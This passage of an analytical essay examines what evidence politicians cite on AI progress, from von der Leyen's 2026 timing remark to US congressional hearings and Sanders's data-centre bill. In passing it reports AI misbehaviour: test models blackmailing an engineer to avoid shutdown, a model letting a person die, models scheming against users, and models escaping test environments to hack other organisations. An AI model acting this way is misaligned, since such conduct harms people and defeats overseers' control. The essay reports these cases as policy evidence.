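A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson said responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". RTÉ reported the exchange in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

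This is a fair account of why the speech mentioned AI, but a less fair account of what von der Leyen said about timing, because "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction. The Commission's best defence is that "approach human reasoning" is a looser phrase than "AGI" or "human-level". A system can come close to human reasoning in mathematics and law without being able to do most people's jobs.

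However, her comparison with 2050 makes less sense the more loosely the phrase is read. If "approach human reasoning" means solving difficult problems about as well as an educated person, it was a plausible forecast for 2026. But an estimate of 2050 for machines that match people at everything would then be about a different event, and the example would lose the 24-year leap that made it striking. If the phrase instead means what those older surveys meant, the comparison works, but she was predicting something close to AGI within 19 months.

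### How others retold the sentence

Reporters covering the letter had von der Leyen's exact words, and several still described her claim as stronger than it was.

| Source | Description of her claim |
|---|---|
| RTÉ, on the letter | AI would "approach human reasoning" next year |
| MLex | AI would reach human-level reasoning by next year |
| Euractiv's opening sentence | AI would soon reach parity with human intelligence |
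| Walsh | AI will reach human levels of reasoning in 2026 |
| Combs's headline | Comments on "superintelligence" |

RTÉ and the line introducing Euractiv's article kept von der Leyen's word "approach", but Euractiv's opening sentence changed it to parity. *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, an aggregator post by saubeidl, includes both Euractiv lines. Its summary also wrongly refers to a scientific consensus that parity is unlikely before 2050, apparently a misreading of von der Leyen's abandoned estimate as the scientists' view. Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, wrote that she had given the speech "last week", when she had given it six months earlier. Combs quoted her correctly in the article, but the headline said she had talked about superintelligence, which she had not mentioned. The signatories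 had used that word about the executives' claims, which may explain the error.

Sympathetic organisations also reused the sentence. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote that AI's capabilities were evolving at an extraordinary pace and quoted von der Leyen to show that this had surprised even senior policymakers. If her surprise came partly from claims by the companies building the technology, it is weak evidence about the technology itself. Someone who read Amodei's forecast in one article and hers in another might count them as two independent opinions.

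Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the same think tank, used the sentence more carefully. They quoted it to show that European politicians now discuss AGI. After reviewing about 300 sources, they gave their own plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, for AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

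### Her date at the end of 2026

On an ordinary reading of "approach human reasoning", von der Leyen was right. By December 2025, Negele and colleagues could already cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and superhuman scores on PhD-level science tests. They also reported that models had trouble noticing a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo and that Anthropic's Claude could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models have become much more capable since then, so her predicted date looks more plausible now than when the signatories objected.

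The signatories had called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". "Inaccurate" now looks wrong, but "unscientific" may still be fair, because it concerns how the Commission arrived at the date, and a correct forecast can rest on poor sources. If von der Leyen had used the same method to repeat a chief executive's equally confident claim about robots, she could have been badly wrong. Her correct forecast also does not show that the executives were right about AGI, since she predicted something weaker.

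### Whether hype steers EU spending

A week after the letter, two of its supporters, Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, argued more broadly in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the Commission relies on American technology executives when it makes AI policy and that taxpayers bear the cost. Shrishak works for ICCL and had received information from the Commission about its AI spending. Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin.

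Negele and colleagues' best evidence is the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for making Europe a leader in AI. In it, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". In a longer extract that Negele and colleagues quote, it describes AGI as "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". The speech described a weaker capability, and only as a passing example.

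The passage is hedged, though, because a leap "towards" AGI need not reach it, and almost any large improvement would qualify. "The next generation" suggests that the leap is near without giving a year. The wording shows that the Commission had accepted the industry's idea of where AI was heading, but not that it had adopted any executive's predicted date.

It also can't show that the expectation of AGI led to the spending. The Commission launched the plan in April 2025, according to CNRS's *Artificial intelligence*, so the budget speech in May did not inspire it. The largest sum dates from February, when von der Leyen announced that she aimed to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €50 billion from the EU, as Fortune (2025) reported. Executives were already predicting AGI by then, so their forecasts could have influenced the decision, but so could the wish to keep up with the United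 States and China or to depend less on American suppliers.

The budget she was arguing for in May gives the claim even less support. When she presented her €2 trillion proposal that July, Euronews (2025) reported that it was inspired by the succession of crises she had faced in office. In the May speech, she had listed the pandemic, floods in Italy and Russia's invasion of Ukraine before mentioning AI. She said a new competitiveness fund would support AI, along with space, defence and biotechnology, but gave no amount for AI.

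Shrishak and Birhane's figures are mostly costs of using AI and computing in general. The Commission expects its internal tool, GPT@EC, to cost about €7 million over three years. The tool relies on cloud contracts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The Commission paid the two companies nearly €200 million under these contracts between 2020 and 2024, starting well before ChatGPT's release. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These may be bad decisions, but a government that didn't expect AGI might still want a chatbot for its staff and more data centres for its companies.

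Campaigners could test the larger claim with a request like the one ICCL made about the speech. They could ask the Commission for the sources behind the AGI passage in the AI Continent plan and for earlier drafts of the data-centre target. If officials raised the target after they came to expect AGI, and gave that as their reason, Shrishak and Birhane would have much stronger evidence than a sentence in a budget speech.

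## What legislators cite when they discuss AI progress

The sources for von der Leyen's sentence became public only because a campaign group asked for them. Members of the US Congress name many of their sources aloud in hearings and speeches, which official reporters transcribe word for word. The transcripts show what members offered as evidence, but not what first persuaded them or what their staff had been reading.

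### Seven kinds of evidence

Two hearings from 2025 and two documents from 2026 contain examples of nearly everything members of Congress cite when discussing AI progress. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) in June, and the House Oversight Committee held *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) in September. The documents are a February speech by Senator Bernie Sanders in the Congressional Record and an August letter to the Speaker of the House from Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026).

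| Kind of evidence | Who cited it | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's forecast | Nancy Mace, September 2025 | "Elon Musk has said that, as early as 2026, we would have singularity" |
| News report | Raja Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | "it was reported that OpenAI's chief scientists wanted to" build a bunker |
| Scientist's warning | Sanders, February 2026, on Geoffrey Hinton and others | "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI" |
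| Company briefing | Krishnamoorthi, June 2025, to Anthropic's Jack Clark | "you told us in a previous meeting" |
| Test result | Krishnamoorthi, June 2025, on an Anthropic experiment | "Alex chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human" |
| Incident | Casar and colleagues, August 2026 | "their test models have hacked other organizations" |
| Fiction | Krishnamoorthi, June 2025, on "The Matrix" | "a form of artificial general intelligence" |

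The kinds overlap. For example, the bunker story is a news report about something people at OpenAI had said, so two researchers could easily put it in different rows. No member in these four documents cites a government agency briefing, but this is weak evidence that members received none, since they can't discuss classified briefings in public.

Some evidence fits none of the seven. Suhas Subramanyam described a job fair in his Virginia district where he expected to meet laid-off federal workers but met even more IT students and graduates who couldn't find work. John McGuire asked an AI chatbot how many acres of solar panels American AI would need by 2030 and gave the subcommittee its answer, 500,000.

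### The June 2025 hearing

The China committee's hearing was about how the United States could stay ahead in AI. Its witnesses were Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank.

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with pictures and clips, showing a paralysed woman who could speak again thanks to AI, then a local television report of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and then the last humans fighting the machines in "The Matrix". He told his colleagues that the film's machines were AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then told the bunker story and described the bill he was working on, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and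 to obey the laws that apply to people.

A film is not evidence that AGI is near, and Krishnamoorthi gave no date for it. But the clip showed in a few seconds what he meant by losing control, and he at least defined his term, which executives often fail to do.

Several claims became stronger or broader as speakers repeated them during the 100-minute hearing. Krishnamoorthi had said that OpenAI's scientists *wanted* to build a bunker. Minutes later, Beall credited him with saying that the architects of these systems "are purchasing remote bunkers". Beall had said people might be growing numb to headlines about the AI race with China, and Dusty Johnson of South Dakota recalled this as headlines "about all of the dangers of AI". These changes resemble the ones headline writers make, but here the speakers made them.

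Jill Tokuda of Hawaii based her last question on Beall's testimony, which she said made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Beall's spoken testimony was more cautious, though his written statement may have been blunter. He said that Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners were warning of "potential catastrophic issues", and that "it might not be hyperbole" to speak of a crisis if a hostile country developed superintelligence. Tokuda asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's mistake could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers.

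Her question drew on testimony from Beall, who didn't work for an AI company, but executives' expectations may still have contributed to it. Beall had told the committee that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, and had then cited a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI could come before anyone was ready. A member who relied on Beall was therefore hearing secondhand what people in the industry believed.

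Clark gave the only dates for powerful AI, and his wording varied. In his opening statement, he said a system like "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He later told Darin LaHood that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". He told Seth Moulton "single-digit years" and Tokuda "several years". When Ro Khanna later asked when the government would need standard tests, Clark said without qualification that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027". A reporter could have quoted any of these accurately. Clark never said how anyone would recognise such a system, so his date will be hard to check.

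No member repeated the date. They were much more interested in what Claude had done in tests. Neal Dunn of Florida had seen in Clark's newsletter that Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, and asked whether he should worry about his computer turning on him. Krishnamoorthi raised another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die. Clark explained that researchers had deliberately put the models in extreme situations, and Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes."

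After a week that included this hearing, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, said lawmakers were showing an awareness "unthinkable just months ago", though it acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. The remarks it quoted or summarised concern loss of control, automated AI research and safety standards, and none includes a year. Members of Congress can evidently take AGI seriously without repeating anyone's forecast of when it will come.

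### Musk's date in the September hearing

Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired the September hearing, did name an executive and a year, saying that according to Musk the "singularity" could come as early as 2026. She kept his hedge but didn't say where she had found the forecast. She also didn't mention his better-known prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, then a little over three months away.

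Mace then asked Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, what the word meant, a question Marcus complains journalists don't ask. Hammond gave two meanings: a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and the moment when AI systems can build their own successors. He called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" and leaned towards 2029, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave in 1999 for human-level AI.

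A few minutes later McGuire told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". He then asked another witness for her date, and nobody corrected him. The official record therefore shows a congressman attributing Musk's date to an economist who had just called it aggressive. Someone who read only that line of the transcript would think that an expert with no AI company to promote agreed with Musk.

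In his opening statement, Hammond told the subcommittee that Clark, an Anthropic executive, had "testified recently" that transformative AI could arrive as soon as the end of 2026. Clark had given the forecast to one House committee and Hammond repeated it to another, so it did not need news coverage to reach both.

Eli Crane of Arizona came closest of any member to citing the press as the source of an executive's forecast. He recalled a hearing "a couple months back" to which "we brought in an article". In it, "one of the AI titans" had said that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone within one to five years. Crane named neither the executive nor the publication. The numbers match a forecast by Amodei, who had said that AI *could* displace those jobs. The list of documents from the full House Oversight Committee's June hearing, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial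 Intelligence* (2025), includes no such article, so Crane may have meant a different hearing, or a colleague may have held up the article without entering it into the record.

### Forecasts in a Senate speech and a bill

A web search for 2026 pages of the Congressional Record that mention superintelligence with "Dario Amodei" or "Sam Altman" finds Sanders's February 25 speech. This narrow search would miss a senator who named only Musk or used only the term "AGI". It also excludes Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, so it doesn't show how often British legislators cite AI executives' forecasts.

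Sanders relied on executives more heavily than anyone at the two hearings. He quoted Musk, Bill Gates, Suleyman, Amodei and Hassabis, and introduced several of the quotations by asking senators to hear from the leaders of the AI revolution "in their own words". Amodei's statement that AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" in "a few years" came closest to a dated AGI forecast. Sanders also read out the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter to describe what the company wanted to build. He did not use the term itself or name any news outlet.

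Sanders made two of the quotations sound stronger than the originals. Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months was about professional tasks, but Sanders put the words "most white-collar work" before the quotation, which makes it sound much more like a forecast about jobs. Hassabis had said that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two and got "100 times the impact". Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time would be 100 times the pace, but only ten times the total change.

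Sanders told the Senate both that billionaires were developing AI to increase their wealth and power and that it should listen carefully to their predictions. These positions are compatible, because a speaker can distrust people and still use their statements as evidence. But such statements are stronger evidence when the people making them have no reason to exaggerate, and a company that sells AI gains if investors believe AI will replace most workers. Sanders briefly raised this possibility ("Are they exaggerating?") and answered "Perhaps." He also had other evidence, including the research group METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, and a Stanford study of falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

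He ended by announcing legislation to ban new AI data centres. Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which followed in March, turns the quotations into findings, the statements at the start of a bill that explain why Congress is acting. It begins by listing ten people as "leading experts and industry leaders" who have warned of catastrophe. Nine are business leaders, and the tenth is Hinton. The entries for Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg describe plans to use robots and build a data centre rather than give warnings.

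Four of the ten entries include a period of time:

| Executive | Forecast in the draft bill | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Full automation of most white-collar work | 12 to 18 months |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | 1 to 5 years |
| Gates, Microsoft's co-founder | People not needed for most things | Next decade |
| Jim Farley, Ford | Half of US white-collar jobs eliminated | Next decade |

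All four are about work. The bill doesn't include Amodei's prediction that AI will be better than people at essentially everything in a "few years", which is the closest the speech comes to an AGI date.

The draft's findings also don't say when Suleyman spoke, so someone who reads "within the next 12 to 18 months" in a statute will naturally count from the date of the statute. A law stays in print longer than the newspaper reruns of his forecast, which have the same weakness.

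The only hint of press coverage in the list is the word "reportedly" in the entry on Bezos. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dates from June and opens its findings the same way, with industry leaders' warnings and then Musk. Both texts use the phrase "Congress finds", but the findings are only the sponsors' view until Congress passes one of them.

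### Missed dates and sceptics

Witnesses brought up failed forecasts and doubts about AGI more readily than members did. At the June Oversight hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reminded Khanna that people had once expected AI to put radiologists out of work. He said a recent New York Times article had reported that there were more radiologists than ever. Speakers rarely cited both a missed forecast and the newspaper that had checked it. Khanna said he shared Thierer's optimism about technology, then returned to unemployment among young graduates.

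At the September hearing, the Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, said that people like her were "far more skeptical of AGI". She wanted Congress to deal with fraud, bias and privacy while researchers monitored what was still unknown. Mace had already said that some experts expected AGI within a few years, while others thought it decades away or impossible. Her summary was fairer than many headlines, but she gave a name only for the early date.

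Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has said that many people in the industry think AGI is very far off, but that he doesn't want "to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". Nobody at the 2025 hearings mentioned that an AI executive had missed a predicted date for AGI, and neither did Sanders in his speech. Sanders quoted Musk on jobs eight weeks after the date by which Musk had predicted AI would be smarter than any human.

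### Two surveys of what members think

Two people have tried to classify the views of everyone in Congress on AI. One spent a few hundred dollars having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about human extinction and how much they focused on China.

Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, from both parties, appeared to take AGI seriously, but most of the members who scored highest on concern about extinction were Democrats.

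These numbers are rough. The author wrote much of the code with AI, checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores and called them noisy. A member with no quotations may have spoken on local radio or in a hearing transcript that Claude never opened. The evidence shown for some of the 20 or so members is also weak. Only four have a quotation using the term AGI, and for Dan Crenshaw of Texas the audit mentions only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The quotations for Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda both come from the June 2025 China hearing, so a member on a different committee might have left no quotation to find.

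A score can be right even when the quotation supporting it is weak. Eric Burlison of Missouri is on the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which almost any politician might say. But he had clearly thought about AI improving itself. At the September hearing, he read out I. J. Good's passage about a machine that designs better machines and entered into the record Google's article about AlphaEvolve, its AI system that writes algorithms.

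For the other survey, Anusha Mathur of the Washington news site NOTUS collected statements and bills in 2026 and classified members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. She reports finding enough material to classify 256 members, although her party totals add up to 255. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the opposite view from those groups.

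Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their label was right, and adjusted her list after they replied. Anxious Democratic press officers objected to "critical", and that category ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats. Without those changes, roughly two-thirds of the Democrats would have counted as critical. Dave Min of California, who had publicly warned of "a revolution on our hands", moved to "mixed" after sending a milder statement. It is hard to say which of his labels is more accurate, since the first relied on one vivid remark and the second on what his office wanted a reporter to print.

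The surveys seem to disagree about partisanship because they measured different things. A Republican who wants fewer rules so that America can build AGI before China would count as taking AGI seriously in one survey and as positive about AI in the other. Neither survey recorded where members got their ideas. A researcher could do that with fairly little work, because the audit's quotations for every member are public and each could be labeled by the kind of evidence it mentions.

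### Whether incidents replaced forecasts in 2026

In February 2026 Sanders based his case largely on executives' predictions. On August 10, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 18 other House members wrote to demand hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They began with what AI systems had already done, citing announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's model had reportedly escaped its test environment and operated on the internet for days before attacking another company. Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it had failed to detect for months.

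Forecasts come second in the letter. It says that "AI CEOs" have predicted unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression, but it doesn't name the CEOs or give a date for the unemployment or for AGI.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report on Min's website, describes an April meeting at which many members of a House subcommittee worried about Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model could apparently get past conventional cybersecurity. Crane asked the panel whether, in racing to build AI, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Burlison praised one panellist's use of AI in factories as "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen".

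These documents are weak evidence that legislators shifted during the year from citing forecasts to citing demonstrated abilities and incidents. Casar's letter is a single document from one wing of one party, written within weeks of the break-ins, when anyone would have mentioned them. The account of the April meeting is a news story, and its reporter may have left out forecasts that members cited. The subjects also differ, since Sanders was talking mainly about jobs and the letter is mainly about security.

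A year before the break-ins, members may already have preferred evidence of what AI had done to predictions of what it would do. At the June 2025 hearing, they asked more about Anthropic's experiments than about the date Clark predicted. That month, Scott Perry of Pennsylvania also entered into the Oversight Committee's record a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, on models' ability to scheme against their users. If members did already prefer such evidence, they had more of it to cite in 2026, but their habit hadn't changed.

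Incidents also can't replace forecasts entirely. A break-in is good evidence that a company failed to contain its model, and the victim can confirm that it happened, but it provides very little evidence about how many accountants will have jobs in 2030. Legislators who want to act before mass unemployment arrives have to cite somebody's prediction, and the letter cites one as soon as it starts discussing workers.

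Legislators still relied on the companies for information after the change. Casar and his colleagues knew about the break-ins from OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, and Dunn knew about the blackmail experiment from what Clark wrote. That may be one reason the letter asks for executives to answer questions under oath and for independent experts to testify.

A better test would take every hearing that a few committees held in 2025 and 2026, label each piece of evidence a member cited, and compare hearings on the same subject from the months before and after the break-ins. It would have to count members and witnesses separately, because a single Anthropic witness who cited forecasts many times could make it look as if members of Congress cited them often.

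### Evidence for a decision already made

Even a complete count of citations wouldn't show that the evidence changed anyone's mind. In June 2025 Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that Congress should keep tax credits for clean energy because America couldn't win the race to superintelligence without far more electricity. Three months later McGuire, a Virginia Republican, also argued that winning the AI race required more energy, but he wanted coal, natural gas and nuclear power, "not solar panels". Both may have been sincere, but each favored the energy policy his party already wanted, and probably neither based it on anything he had learned about AI.

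Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the same accusation against the data centre bill. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026), she says the bill's sponsors started with the moratorium and then gathered unrelated fears to justify it. She adds that none of those fears, if "pursued in good faith", would lead to a halt in construction.

Omaar can't know the order in which Sanders reached his views, and Sanders presented the evidence and the proposal in the same speech. Her criticism fits some parts of the bill better than others. The bill would halt construction until laws were passed to protect household electricity bills, ensure union jobs and share AI companies' wealth with the public. A senator could want all of that even if every executive on the list turned out to be wrong. The case for requiring government approval of AI products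 before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity", depends much more on how powerful AI becomes.

Legislators also have political reasons to form an opinion about AI first and then look for support. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, the Democratic consultant Eddie Vale says that a technology "in the news a lot" always attracts ambitious politicians. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who co-wrote an AI safety bill, told the site that there was "earth-shattering AI news practically every week". Coverage could therefore influence what members work on, as agenda-setting research would predict, even if none of them cites an article.

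The claims that persuade a member of Congress may never appear in a transcript. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island told Mathur that he first realised how important AI was in 2023, when Nancy Pelosi said it was the biggest issue Congress would face. Jay Obernolte, a former computer scientist who leads on AI for House Republicans, says that colleagues rely on members with a technical background. A forecast that convinced Pelosi or Obernolte could influence dozens of votes by members who might not know which executive had made it.

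The best sign that evidence mattered would be that a politician changed position after seeing it. NOTUS reports that Vice President JD Vance, long an advocate of light regulation, had begun to call for stronger restrictions by July 2026, but it doesn't report why. Where nobody has changed position, a weaker test is whether a proposal would still make sense without the evidence cited for it. Sanders's conditions on electricity bills would still make sense, but Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, which he introduced to his colleagues with a film clip and a story about a bunker, would have nothing to regulate if AGI never came.
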